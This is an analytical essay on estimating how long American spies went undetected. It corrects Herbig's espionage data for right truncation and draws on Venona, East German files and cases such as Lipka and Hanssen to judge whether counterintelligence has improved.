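Spies also stop for reasons unrelated to counterintelligence. They retire, lose their access, get frightened, fall out with their handlers or die. For spies, λ is the yearly chance of stopping for any of these reasons.

Of the 155 known spies in Herbig's data who passed information, 38 spied for less than a year, 61 for between one and five years, and 56 for five years or more. If the same share had stopped each year, a share of roughly 18% would leave 56 still spying after five years. This is close to the figure for cartels and can be misread in the same way, because it includes every way spying can end. It also leaves out long careers that nobody has discovered yet.

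At a constant rate of 18% a year, about 29 of the 155 spies would have finished within the first year, but 38 did. Either the risk is highest in the first year, or spies differ and the careless ones finish sooner. If they differ, the known durations are biased, but we can't tell in which direction without knowing whether spies vary more in how easy they are to catch or in how soon they would stop anyway.

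Another difference from the cartel model is that counterintelligence can discover spies decades after they stop. In those cases, the discovery lag is much longer than the duration of the spying. Harrington and Wei assume that the authorities find a cartel while it is active, in the year it collapses, or never.

Robert Lipka began spying for the Soviet Union in the 1960s, but the FBI began to suspect him only in the early 1990s. *Former Intelligence Analyst Arrested for Espionage (23 FEB 1996)* (Thompson, 2026), an article by an Army historian, describes his case. The Army sent Lipka to the NSA in 1964, when he was 19, and his job was to take classified reports off the teleprinters and deliver or destroy them. In September 1965 he went to the Soviet embassy and offered to sell documents, and he eventually earned about $27,000. He took more documents with him when he left the NSA in August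 1967. He later broke off contact, told the KGB that he had been a double agent all along so that it would leave him alone, and became a schoolteacher in Pennsylvania. An undercover agent posing as a Russian contacted him in 1993, and the FBI arrested him on February 23, 1996.

Herbig's published list of spies dates Lipka's start to September 1965 and his arrest to February 1996, a gap of 30 years, but it has no column for when a spy stopped. Lipka had access to new NSA documents for only about two of those years. How long he spied depends on when he stopped selling the documents he had kept, and the sources disagree. The Spokesman-Review reported from his plea hearing that the prosecutor had wanted to try him for sales between 1965 and 1967. Thompson thinks he may have continued into the early 1970s. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-GI Charged as Soviet Spy in Cold War Era*, the original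 charge extended to the mid-1970s. So he spied for somewhere between two and about ten years, while his discovery lag, counted to 1993, was about 27 years, and the FBI took nearly three more years to arrest him.

Prosecutors usually have to use the dates they can prove. Harrington and Wei make a similar point about cartels, whose official starting date is often the earliest date supported by evidence, or one the companies negotiated with the authorities. Recorded durations are therefore more likely to be too short than too long.

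It can even be hard to say what ended a conspiracy. Jack Dunlap, Lipka's predecessor in the NSA job, also sold secrets to the KGB. According to the Los Angeles Times, he killed himself, apparently because he feared that the NSA was about to find him out. It is therefore unclear whether to attribute the end of his spying to his death or to the threat of detection. Harrington and Wei describe the same difficulty with a cartel that breaks up after a customer complains but before any formal investigation begins.

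### Better detection can lengthen the average delay

Treating lags as durations can lead to exactly the wrong conclusion. In the situation with poor detection, spies last ten years on average and counterintelligence catches only about 10% of them in the act. If nobody ever looks into old cases, the average lag among known spies is ten years and about 90% of spies are never found. Now suppose a foreign archive opens, and half of the spies who had stopped by themselves are discovered 20 years after they stopped. For every 100 spies, counterintelligence now knows of ten it caught in the act, with an average lag of ten years, and 45 it found later, with an average lag of 30. The share who are never found has fallen to 45%, but the average lag has risen from ten years to 26.

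An analyst who mistook the 26 years for the average time spies operate would conclude that fewer than 4% of them stop or get caught each year, when the true figure is 10%. The analyst might also conclude that counterintelligence had become worse, although it had just identified more than five times as many spies. A rise in the average lag can mean that spies are evading detection longer, or that investigators are getting better at solving old cases. Lipka is in the data largely because Soviet insiders changed sides. Without them, he would be missing from the list of known American spies, and the average lag would be slightly shorter.

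Recording when each spy stopped would remove some of this confusion. It would also set an upper limit on the share of spies that counterintelligence catches while they are still active. If 30 of 100 known spies had stopped before anyone discovered them, that share is at most 70%, because counting the spies who are still unknown could only lower it.

### What a long lag proves about one spy

We can infer very little about how many other spies there were from the 27 years it took to discover Lipka, but we do know that every safeguard that applied to him failed for at least the two years in which he was taking documents out of the NSA. He told a witness that he hid them inside his shirt or wrapped them around his legs, because the guards searched briefcases and packages but not people. This was soon after Dunlap's death, and Lipka later said that a colonel had threatened to personally shoot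 him if he turned out to be another Dunlap.

The remaining 25 years are much weaker evidence against the NSA's security. Lipka no longer worked there, so no guard or reinvestigation could have stopped him from taking anything more. The long silence does show that the people who knew about his spying did not tell the FBI, or told it very late. The KGB had known since 1965. The witness said Lipka had admitted selling NSA material in the winter of 1966–67, while he still worked there. Thompson writes that Lipka's former wife reported him in 1993, but the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Claims Lipka Said He Spied 'Strictly for Money'* says the FBI approached the witness after a KGB defector had provided leads.

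A long delay also means the damage stayed hidden. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, wrote that during the Vietnam War Lipka, a young soldier at the NSA, gave the KGB the agency's daily and weekly top-secret reports to the White House, along with messages about American troop movements around the world. Until the early 1990s, the NSA had no way of knowing which of those reports he had sold.

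## Are spies being caught sooner than they used to be?

Security has changed a great deal since Lipka began spying in the 1960s. If it has also improved, spies who began more recently should have had shorter careers. Herbig reports that they did, a trend she calls "heartening." Of the known spies who began between 1947 and 1979, 37% were active for five years or more, compared with 26% of those who began in the 1980s and 18% of those who began between 1990 and 2015.

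The percentages are correct, but they are weak evidence that investigators now catch spies sooner. The first drop comes from people who failed at their first attempt, and much of the second comes from the date the data end.

### Two declines with different causes

Herbig's percentages include people whom the authorities intercepted before any information changed hands. Leaving them out changes the picture:

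| Began spying | Known spies | Active 5+ years | Share of all known spies | Share of those who passed information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 25 | 37% | 40% |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 19 | 26% | 42% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 12 | 18% | 25% |

The number of people intercepted at their first attempt rose from six in the first group to 29 in the second, which lowered the share with long careers. But known spies who got past that point were as likely to last five years in the 1980s as before.

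The drop after 1990 remains when we leave out the interceptions, but it is still hard to interpret because of *right truncation*, which means that the dataset lacks every case discovered after it closed. Someone who began spying in 2012 could not appear with a five-year career in data that end in 2015. Of the spies who started recently, the data include only those caught quickly, which makes detection look fast for any recent group.

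Six of the 36 people PERSEREC added to its lists after 2008 had begun spying before 1990: Amen Ahmed Ali, Dongfan Chung, Ben-Ami Kadish, Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers, and Marta Velazquez. All six spied for at least five years. Adding them raised the share of known spies from the 1980s who lasted that long from 21% (15 of 70) to 26% (19 of 74). That share was still rising two decades after the 1980s ended, and the share for the most recent group will probably rise too.

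As a rough correction, leaving out the 21 people who began after 2005, none of whom had a long career, gives 12 long careers among 46 people, or 26%, the same as in the 1980s. Some difference may remain among those who passed information. PERSEREC's successive tables imply that the authorities intercepted between six and 15 of the 46, so long careers make up between 30% and 39% of the rest, compared with 42% in the 1980s. Even this comparison is biased toward shorter careers in the recent group, because investigators have had longer to find the spies of the 1980s.

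The mix of offenses has also changed. Classic espionage, in which someone passes government secrets to a foreign state, accounts for 95% of the 1980s group but 78% of the group since 1990. Seven people in the recent group gave information to other Americans, usually journalists, and all were arrested in less than five years. Once a newspaper prints a secret, the government knows that someone has leaked it, whereas a foreign state that receives a secret has good reason to keep quiet about it.

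### Counting the long gaps

Herbig's appendix lists when each of the 209 people began spying and when each was arrested, so we can count the long gaps. The last column of the table below gives the longest gap the data could contain for anyone who began in each decade.

| Decade spying began | Known spies | Arrested after 10+ years | Longest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 5 | 1 | over 70 years |
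| 1950s | 11 | 3 | 66 years |
| 1960s | 23 | 5 | 56 years |
| 1970s | 29 | 10 | 46 years |
| 1980s | 74 | 14 | 36 years |
| 1990s | 28 | 3 | 26 years |
| 2000s | 32 | 0 | 16 years |
| 2010s | 7 | 0 | 6 years |

Only three of the 36 long gaps belong to people who began in 1990 or later: George Gari, Sami Latchin and Katrina Leung. Nobody who began in the 2010s could have reached ten years, so the zero for that decade is no evidence that spies are being caught sooner. The zero for the 2000s is only weak evidence, since only people who began in the first half of that decade could have reached ten years.

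The dates are imperfect. The appendix gives Donald King's arrest as "80/30/3," which has an impossible month and a year nine years before he began, and Benjamin Bishop's start as the 15th month of 2012. Neither error affects the table, because both men's gaps were short. The appendix also dates Velazquez's arrest to June 2002, two years before her indictment. PERSEREC has changed the starting year for Ali Mohamed, an Army sergeant who helped Al Qaeda, from 1986 to 1989, which shortens his gap from about 12 years to nine and removes him from the table. For many people only the starting year is known, so the gaps for three of the 36 (Gari, David Boone and Subrahmanyam Kota) may have been a few months short of ten years.

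A fair comparison gives every group the same amount of time to be caught. We can take only people arrested within ten years of starting and ask how many took five years or more to catch. The recent group must then be limited to those who began by 2005, because anyone who started later had less than ten years before the data closed. We can do the same with a 20-year limit, using those who began by 1995.

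| Began spying | Arrested within 10 years | Of these, after 5+ years | Arrested within 20 years | Of these, after 10+ years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1980 | 49 | 10 (20%) | 57 | 8 (14%) |
| 1980s | 60 | 11 (18%) | 67 | 7 (10%) |
| 1990 to 2005 (or 1995) | 43 | 9 or 10 (21–23%) | 20 | 3 (15%) |

The downward trend disappears when the comparison is limited to spies caught within ten years of starting. In each period, about a fifth of them had lasted at least five years. The appendix contains no arrest after November 2013, so it covers less than ten years for people who began in 2004 or 2005. Leaving them out raises the share for the recent period slightly, to between 24% and 26%.

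With only 43 cases in the recent group, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. Even that range is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the cases were independent, and some were not. Antonio Guerrero and Nilo Hernandez, two of the nine slow catches, belonged to the same Cuban network, and the FBI arrested both on the same day in 1998. The table therefore can't rule out a moderate improvement or a moderate decline.

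### Reading the delays backwards

Epidemiologists had the same problem in the 1980s, when they tried to measure how long people with HIV took to develop AIDS. Doctors could date infections caused by blood transfusions. But nobody knew how many such infections there were, and researchers could identify only the people who had already developed AIDS. People with long incubation periods were missing, just as spies who take a long time to catch are missing from a list of caught spies. Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS*, solved part of the problem by analyzing the process in reverse time.

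We can't study delays in the usual way, working forward in time, because we don't know how many spies are undiscovered. That method would require us to calculate what share of the spies still undiscovered after five years are found in the next five. We can instead work backward and calculate what share of the spies found within ten years of starting were found within the first five. All of these spies are on the list, provided we count only those who began at least ten years before it closed.

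Suppose a list closes at the end of 2020, and that investigators find half of all the spies they will ever find within five years, another 30% in the next five, and the last 20% in the five after that. Suppose also that 100 spies who will eventually be found began at the start of 2006, 200 at the start of 2011, and 200 at the start of 2016. The list then contains these cases:

| Began | Found within 5 years | Found in years 5–10 | Found in years 10–15 |
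|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 2011 | 100 | 60 | not yet observable |
| 2016 | 100 | not yet observable | not yet observable |

Of the 360 spies on the list, investigators found 250 within five years. That is 69%, when the true figure is 50%. The correction starts with the longest delays and works down:

1. Only the 2006 group could have delays of more than ten years. Investigators found 80 of its 100 spies within ten years, or 80%.
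2. The 2006 and 2011 groups could both have delays of five to ten years. Together they include 240 spies found within ten years, of whom investigators found 150 within five, or 62.5%.
3. Multiplying the two gives the share found within five years: 80% × 62.5% = 50%.

The method gives the right answer without using the number of spies who began each year, even though that number doubled between 2006 and 2011. The uncorrected figures become less accurate when betrayal rises. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* explains that right truncation has the largest effect while an epidemic is growing, because many of the infected caught the disease recently, and those among them with long delays have not yet appeared in the data.

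The equal-time comparison in the previous table is one step of this procedure, which we can now complete for spies who began in 1990 or later. Among 20 spies caught within 20 years, investigators caught 17 (85%) within ten. Among 43 caught within ten years, they caught 33 or 34 (77% to 79%) within five. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of spies caught within 20 years who were caught within five, which is 65% to 67%. The same share is 68% for spies who began before 1980 and 73% for those who began in the 1980s.

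Before the correction, the share of spies arrested within five years seems to climb steadily, from 57% before 1980 to 66% in the 1980s and more than 80% since. The recent group's share is about the same as the first group's once the correction is applied.

This calculation combines people who began spying at different times, so it assumes that those who began between 1996 and 2005 will show the same pattern of long delays as those who began between 1990 and 1995. A single event can make that assumption wrong. The opening of East German files after the Cold War led to several arrests of people who had begun in the 1970s and 1980s, and investigators may never get a comparable source of evidence on spies who began later.

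### What the correction cannot recover

In the example, the method gives the share of spies found within 15 years who were found within five. If another 500 spies were found only after 20 years, the list would contain the same 360 names and the method would still give 50%. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, call this a problem of identifiability, meaning that no analysis of the data can determine the full pattern of delays. The problem is worst early in an epidemic, when nobody has been observed for long.

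The correction also leaves out everyone who is never found. *Modeling delay to diagnosis for Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* uses it to estimate how many patients a register had missed because doctors had not yet diagnosed them. Those patients usually receive a diagnosis eventually because the disease gets steadily worse, but a spy who stops in time may never be discovered. As with the durations of cartels, we can't use the delays of those who were caught to estimate how many such spies there are.

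Of the 142 known spies who began before 1990, the authorities arrested 18 more than 20 years after they started. By 2015, only people who had begun by 1995 could have been arrested after that long a delay.

### Three arrests after the data closed

Some of the missing cases have since appeared. In December 2023 the FBI arrested Victor Manuel Rocha, a former US ambassador to Bolivia who, according to prosecutors, had worked for Cuba since 1981. That 42-year gap is nine years longer than the longest in Herbig's appendix, that of Larry Chin, who spied for China.

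Peter Debbins, a former Army Special Forces officer, admitted conspiring with Russian military intelligence from December 1996 to January 2011. The FBI arrested him in August 2020, more than 23 years after he began and nine years after the end of the period he admitted to.

Alexander Yuk Ching Ma, a former CIA officer, began passing secrets to China in March 2001, and the FBI arrested him in August 2020. The 19 years between those dates overstate how long he went undetected. The Justice Department later disclosed that the FBI already knew of his ties to Chinese intelligence when it hired him as a contract linguist in 2004, and that it hired him in order to watch him. He therefore went undetected for about three years at most, and the other 16 years passed between discovery and arrest.

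Adding the three men changes the count of gaps of ten years or more as follows:

| Decade spying began | In Herbig's data | With the three later cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 14 of 74 | 15 of 75 |
| 1990s | 3 of 28 | 4 of 29 |
| 2000s | 0 of 32 | 1 of 33 |

Only the 2010s row is still based on a zero. But we should not calculate new rates from this table, since these three cases are in it because they took so long to catch. A proper update would add everyone caught since 2015, including those caught quickly, such as Nathan Laatsch, a Defense Intelligence Agency employee who tried to give classified information to a foreign government. *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the FBI set up a dead drop, a hiding place where he was to leave the material for collection, and intercepted what he left.

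The newest arrests can't be placed in the table. In November 2026 British authorities arrested a senior American soldier based at a NATO headquarters in England on suspicion of spying for Russia, according to CBS News' *U.S. soldier accused of spying linked to Russia arrested in the U.K*. The delay can't be measured until investigators establish whether the soldier spied, and since when.

### Better enforcement can lengthen the delays

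Even with perfect data, we couldn't tell from a change in the average delay before spies are caught whether counterintelligence had improved, because better enforcement also changes who is left to catch. Harrington and Chang (2009) worked this out for price-fixing in *Modeling the Birth and Death of Cartels*.

In their model, companies in many industries occasionally get the chance to form a cartel, and do so if it is profitable. A member can always earn more for a while by undercutting the others. When business is unusually good, the temptation is too strong and the cartel collapses. Cheaters can gain more in some industries than in others, so some cartels last longer. Each year there is also some chance that the authorities discover a cartel and fine its members.

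Now suppose the chance of discovery rises, and the companies know it. Cartels become less profitable, and those that were barely worth the risk break up immediately. These tended to be short-lived anyway, so the cartels left to discover are the more durable ones, and the average duration of discovered cartels rises at first. Later it falls, because the higher chance of discovery shortens the lives of the surviving cartels too.

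An example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there are 100 fragile conspiracies, which have lasted two years on average when the authorities discover them, and 100 durable ones, which have lasted eight. If the authorities find 10% of each kind in a year, the conspiracies they catch have lasted five years on average. The authorities then double their discovery rate, and the fragile conspiracies dissolve. The average for the next year's catches rises to about eight years, even though enforcement has improved. Over time it falls to about four and a half years, as the authorities catch the durable conspiracies sooner too.

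The number of spies caught is no better a guide. In Harrington and Chang's model of cartels, a higher chance of discovery always reduces the number of cartels, but the number discovered can rise or fall because the authorities find a larger share of a smaller total.

The initial rise occurs only if the conspiracies closest to giving up are also the short-lived ones. Harrington and Chang describe the reverse case, in which the industries with the least to gain from a cartel also have the steadiest profits, but they think such cases are uncommon. The effect also weakens if business conditions hardly change from year to year, because cartels then rarely collapse on their own.

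The first condition is plausible for spies. A well-publicized wave of arrests would probably scare off the impulsive volunteers who would have failed quickly, not the trained recruits. But counterintelligence often improves in secret, and spies who don't know that the risk has risen have no reason to stop. A spy who does stop can also be found decades later, whereas a cartel in the model is safe soon after it breaks up.

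The share of long careers can also fall without any improvement in counterintelligence if many careless amateurs take up spying. The young enlisted volunteers of the 1980s probably lowered the share this way.

### How much has improved?

The best-supported change is that the authorities have intercepted a larger share of known spies at the very start of their careers since 1980 than before. Right truncation exaggerates this share for spies who began after 1990, because those who take longer to catch are not yet in the total. But it can hardly explain the rise in the 1980s, which came partly from the wave of amateur volunteers.

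For spies who got past the first attempt, Herbig's data are consistent with a modest improvement since the 1980s but do not establish one. When each group is given the same time to be found, the data show no sign that investigators catch a larger share within five years than they did in the early Cold War. But the groups are so small that a change of ten percentage points could easily be missed, so we can't conclude that nothing has improved.

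The data needed for a better answer now exist. By the end of 2025, everyone who began spying by 2005 had been at risk of discovery for at least 20 years. If PERSEREC updated its list, it could repeat the 20-year comparison with all known spies who began between 1990 and 2005, instead of the 20 people available in 2015.

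## What have opened archives and broken codes shown about the spies who were missed?

Waiting for more arrests adds only the spies whom their own side eventually discovers. The foreign services that ran them kept records too, and those records include spies whom nobody on the victim's side suspected. When such records come to light, through a defector, an opened archive or a broken code, researchers can compare them with what counterintelligence knew at the time. This gives an estimate of *recall*, the fraction of real cases that a search finds:

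recall = spies on the foreign list whom the authorities already suspected ÷ all spies on the foreign list

If an archive names 200 spies and counterintelligence already suspected 50 of them, its estimated recall, the share of spies it suspected at that date, is 25%. The estimate is fair only if suspected spies were as likely as the others to be in the archive. This condition is hard to meet, but a foreign service's own records come much closer than a list of arrests does.

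### Soviet cables from the 1940s

The best-documented test is Venona, a secret American program that decrypted Soviet cables. Soviet clerks turned each message into numbers with a codebook, then added random numbers from a "one-time pad," of which the sender and receiver each had a copy. Such a cipher is unbreakable if clerks use each page of the pad only once. But the Soviet manufacturer had duplicated some pages, which let American codebreakers remove the random numbers and work on the underlying code. They began in 1943, first read parts of KGB messages in 1946, and had translated about 3,000 messages when the program ended in 1980.

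This evidence is valuable because a factory's mistake had nothing to do with how careful a particular spy was. Spies also could not erase the evidence. William Weisband, the Soviet agent at the NSA's predecessor, worked in the section that studied Russian messages, and the British traitor Kim Philby received summaries of the translations. But the Americans already had copies of the cables, and as the NSA points out in its history *The Venona Story*, the Soviets could not get them back.

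In *Venona*, Haynes and Klehr counted 349 American citizens, immigrants and permanent residents who, according to decrypted cables, had a covert relationship with Soviet intelligence. American investigators could match fewer than half to real names, leaving nearly 200 known only by cover names, such as "Muse," a woman in the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency.

Few of the 349 faced a court. Haynes and Klehr name six whom prosecutors charged: Judith Coplon, Julius Rosenberg, David Greenglass, Klaus Fuchs, Jack Soble and Robert Soblen. The government eased the others it had identified out of their jobs or neutralized them in some other way. The list omits Rosenberg's wife Ethel and the courier Harry Gold, but even twelve people would be only about 3% of the total. Because the cables stayed secret until 1995, historians had to judge Soviet espionage from the trials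 and the disputed testimony of defectors. By the 1980s, Haynes and Klehr write, perhaps most academic historians had concluded that it was minor.

### How many had the FBI already suspected?

To calculate recall, we also need to know how many people on the list the authorities suspected before the codebreakers read the cables. They certainly suspected some of them. In 1945 Elizabeth Bentley, a courier for the KGB, went to the FBI and named several dozen mid-level officials who had helped Soviet intelligence, and the cables later confirmed much of her account. Whittaker Chambers, another former courier, had tried to report Soviet spies years earlier, but officials did not act on what he told them.

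Suppose, for illustration, that the FBI had already suspected 50 of the roughly 160 people whom investigators could name, or 31%. The share suspected on the whole list of 349 would be 14% if the FBI had suspected none of the unnamed people, and 69% if it had suspected all of them. We can't check the unnamed people directly, because nobody can look up "Muse" in the FBI's old files without knowing who she was.

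The low end of this range is more plausible than the high end. According to the NSA, the FBI made most of the American identifications, by searching its files and by intensive investigation. Agents could compare details in the cables, such as a job, a trip or a wife's first name, with the files of people the FBI already suspected. People it had never heard of were harder to identify. The unnamed group therefore probably contains a smaller share of previous suspects than the named group, which would make recall calculated from the named people alone too high.

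Recall also depends on which kind of detection we measure. Bentley's information came from inside the Soviet networks. If we count only the spies whom American security had found without such help, recall in 1945 must have been considerably lower. Even early suspicion did not always stop a spy. The FBI had started to investigate Gregory Silvermaster, who ran a large spy ring in Washington, but Lauchlin Currie, an assistant to President Roosevelt, warned the KGB, and Silvermaster went on spying.

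### How little of the traffic was readable

The list of 349 is also incomplete, because the codebreakers could read only some of the messages they had. The middle column of this table comes from the NSA's history. The last column is a simple calculation of the chance that a spy mentioned in three messages appears in at least one readable message, if each message is equally likely to be readable.

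| Traffic | Share readable | Chance of finding a spy mentioned three times |
|---|---|---|
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1942 | 1.8% | 5% |
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1943 | 15% | 39% |
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1944 | 49% | 87% |
| KGB, Washington to Moscow, 1945 | 1.5% | 4% |

These chances are somewhat too high, because many "readable" messages still had gaps. Three mentions is a realistic number because most of the unidentified cover names in the New York traffic appear three times or fewer.

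Venona gives a fairly good view of the KGB's New York office in 1944 and a poor one of almost everything else. The KGB ran its Washington sources through New York until late 1943. By 1945 its Washington office was sending twice as many messages as New York, but the codebreakers could read hardly any of the Washington messages. They could read no messages from New York between 1939 and 1941, when Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, seems to have been more active in the United States than the KGB. In 1940 the GRU's New York office sent an estimated 992 messages, compared with 335 from the KGB's.

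The gaps affect recall as well as the total. Bentley had worked with networks that reported through the KGB in New York, whose cables the codebreakers had the most success reading. The people she named were therefore more likely to appear in the decrypted cables than a GRU source from 1940, which again makes recall look better than it was. The same overlap is a problem when estimating a total from two incomplete lists.

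### Was everyone with a cover name a spy?

The KGB gave cover names to many people who had nothing to do with espionage, including Roosevelt, who was "Kapitan." In an internal history of Venona, the NSA (1995) warned that being named in the messages was not certain proof of clandestine involvement, and that some of those named could have been helping the FBI.

Haynes and Klehr's list of 349 people is not simply a count of cover names, and it does not include Roosevelt. Victor Navasky, a longtime editor of the magazine *The Nation*, called it "unfair and unproven" to suggest that everyone on the list took part in espionage, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of a Wikipedia article. The writers Walter and Miriam Schneir argued that gaps in the messages make them hard to interpret and that cover names are difficult to match to people.

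Later evidence has largely answered the Schneirs' second point. In the 1990s Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, copied long extracts from the agency's archives into notebooks. The Wilson Center's *Index and Concordance to Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks and Soviet Cables* (2014) reports that the notebooks and the Venona translations give the same real name for nearly 200 cover names, and that the notebooks correct four mistaken Venona identifications. That is an error rate of about 2% where the two can be compared. The notebooks also give real names for more than 60 cover names that the Venona analysts never solved, but more than half of the cover names in the index remain unidentified.

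Navasky's objection is harder to settle, because identifying "Acorn" does not tell us what he thought he was doing. A journalist who talked freely to a Soviet contact might not have known that the contact was an intelligence officer. A "covert relationship" is also broader than betrayal by an insider, since couriers and recruiters could help the KGB without having access to secrets themselves. The 349 are therefore not a count of insiders, and dividing them by the number of government employees would not give a base rate.

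The dispute affects the total more than it affects recall. If 100 of the 349 did not knowingly help Soviet intelligence, and the FBI had suspected none of them, the lowest estimate of recall in the earlier example would rise from 14% (50 of 349) to 20% (50 of 249). Recall would still be low, and the number of previous suspects would still be the bigger source of uncertainty.

### East German files and the arrests of 1997

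East Germany's foreign intelligence service, the HVA, destroyed most of its files in 1990, but the CIA obtained microfilm of its card indexes. The historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs puts the number of West Germans working for the HVA at the end of 1988 at about 1,500. This figure is comparable to the Venona total for wartime America, but it comes from the service's own administrative records rather than scattered cables.

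We would still need to know how many of the 1,500 were already suspected by West German counterintelligence in 1988. We can't work that out from the prosecutions. German prosecutors opened roughly 3,000 cases after reunification, but many of those began because of the newly available evidence, and some concerned people who had stopped spying long before 1988. Courts convicted only a few hundred people, which, as with Venona, is far fewer than had worked for the other side. The indexes, however, can lead us to overcount agents, because the HVA also made cards for people who never worked for it, including some it had merely taken an interest in.

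The HVA's records gave the FBI leads to three spies in the United States: Kurt Stand, a union official; his wife, Theresa Squillacote, a Pentagon lawyer; and their friend James Clark, who had kept his Army clearance while spying. Stand had begun working for East Germany in the early 1970s and brought in the other two. The FBI arrested all three in October 1997, seven years after East Germany ceased to exist.

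The FBI knew from the records whom to watch, but it wanted stronger evidence for a trial. Squillacote had written to a South African official, a Communist whom she admired, so an undercover agent posed as a South African intelligence officer. She gave the agent four classified documents. In her case, as in those of Kendall Myers and Robert Lipka, a spy who refused to meet a stranger would have been much harder to convict. Even if foreign records named every spy, then, convictions would be biased toward those who agreed to such meetings.

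The FBI had arrested Kelly Warren a few months earlier in 1997, but investigators didn't need East German files to find her. She had been an Army clerk in West Germany in the 1980s and belonged to a ring led by Clyde Conrad, a retired sergeant who sold war plans to Hungary. Investigators reached her through another member of the ring, Roderick Ramsay, whom they had arrested in 1990. The four arrests in 1997 thus had at least two separate causes, and the HVA's records exposed only three of the spies.

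### Unknown, unprosecuted or unpublished

When the public learns of a spy decades late, it is tempting to assume that the authorities had missed the spy for all that time. Three people who gave the Soviet Union atomic secrets show why that can be wrong. The dates in this table are approximate:

| Spy | Began | Authorities concluded that the person had spied | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theodore Hall | 1944 | 1950 | 1995–96 |
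| Melita Norwood | late 1930s | 1965 | 1999 |
| George Koval | early 1940s | mid-1950s | 2007 |

Hall was a young physicist at Los Alamos, where American scientists built the atomic bomb. The codebreakers identified him within about six years, but he withstood the FBI's questioning. The only direct evidence against him was in the Venona cables, which the government would not reveal in court, and for 45 years the authorities knew he was a spy but did not prosecute him. Haynes and Klehr consider him a far more valuable source than Greenglass, a machinist who went to prison.

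Norwood was a secretary at a British metals research association that worked on the British bomb project. She is the best example of a spy unknown to the authorities, because the British security service, MI5, did not conclude that she had been an agent for more than 25 years. It then chose not to question her, since doing so might have revealed how much it knew. Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who defected in 1992, brought notes that confirmed her role, but the public learned of her only in 1999, when a book based on his notes appeared.

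Koval, an American-born GRU officer, worked at atomic plants in Tennessee and Ohio and left for the Soviet Union in 1948. By the mid-1950s the FBI was questioning people who had known him, but he was out of reach and could not be tried, and the FBI kept the matter quiet. The silence lasted about four times as long as he had gone undetected. Most Americans first heard his name in 2007, when President Vladimir Putin honored him after his death.

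Anyone estimating recall from public records in 1990 would have counted all three as missed, although the authorities had known about each for at least 25 years. A fair estimate requires the secret files of both sides, and researchers rarely have either.

Officials who do see secret files can make the opposite mistake. In an August 1950 memo, AFSA (1950), the military agency that then ran Venona, reported that the FBI had identified and arrested "all major figures" in the Soviet ring that spied on the bomb project. It said that only some "lesser personalities" were still unidentified, and it expected the FBI to find them. But Hall was free at the time and was never arrested. The Venona analysts also never identified "Quantum" and "Fogel," two other atomic sources who, in Haynes and Klehr's view, were probably more valuable than Greenglass.

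### How often does the other side expose a spy?

A defector's clue is one of the usual ways spies are discovered, according to Pen & Sword's summary of *Soviet and Nazi Defectors* (2024), a book by the intelligence historian Nigel West. That may be right, but it is a general impression rather than a count. Taylor and Snow set out to explain how 139 American spies were caught, but they do not report how many were exposed by defectors.

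Their figures suggest that foreign sources probably exposed no more than about 60% of the spies detected since 1978, and perhaps far fewer. Leaving out spies who defected and escaped, 38% of those detected were caught at their first attempt. Since 1976, the FBI had intercepted at least 16 people who phoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets. Most spies who fail at the first attempt never acquire a foreign file that a defector could bring.

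Sources from the other side seem to matter most for catching spies with long careers. A Chinese intelligence officer who had secretly helped the CIA exposed Larry Chin, who had the longest gap in Herbig's list. Mitrokhin's notes contributed to the case against George Trofimoff, a retired Army Reserve colonel whom the FBI arrested in 2000. The leads to Lipka, Stand, Squillacote and Clark also came from the other side. These are selected, well-known cases, so we can't calculate a percentage from them, but the pattern makes sense. Over a long career, the foreign service accumulates more records of the spy, more of its officers learn about the case, and there are more years in which one of them might change sides.

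### Robert Hanssen

The clearest example is Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked in Soviet counterintelligence. He spied for Moscow in three periods between 1979 and 2001, and betrayed at least three people whom the Soviets then executed. *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants* (Pluta, 2001) lists 27 letters he sent to his handlers and 22 packages he left for them. He gave them more than 6,000 pages of documents and received over $600,000 in cash and diamonds.

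For most of the 1990s the FBI searched for a Soviet mole who turned out to be Hanssen, but it concentrated on an innocent CIA officer. The breakthrough came from a former KGB officer, Aleksandr Shcherbakov. He handed over the KGB's file in Moscow on November 4, 2000, according to Guinness World Records' *Highest sum paid for a single piece of intelligence*. An article reposted by Information Security News cites a book by the espionage writer David Wise, who called Shcherbakov the "Seven Million Dollar Spy" after the price the Americans paid.

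Even the KGB's file did not name Hanssen, because he had never told his handlers who he was. They called him "B," and he signed himself "Ramon Garcia." Time's *The FBI Spy* reports that a piece of plastic garbage bag carried two of his fingerprints, and that two FBI analysts who had worked with him recognized his voice on a 1986 recording. Without the bag and the tape, he might still be known only by a cover name, as "Muse" is.

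Hanssen was two months from mandatory retirement when the FBI arrested him in February 2001. If Shcherbakov had kept the file, Hanssen might well have retired as a mediocre agent with a clean record and been left off every list of American spies.

### What Hanssen's case implies about internal checks

Hanssen's case is weak evidence that internal security checks don't work, because he hardly faced any. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) shows that in 25 years nobody asked him to take a polygraph test or complete a financial disclosure form. He put KGB cash into a savings account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. His only background reinvestigation, in 1996, raised warning signs that nobody resolved.

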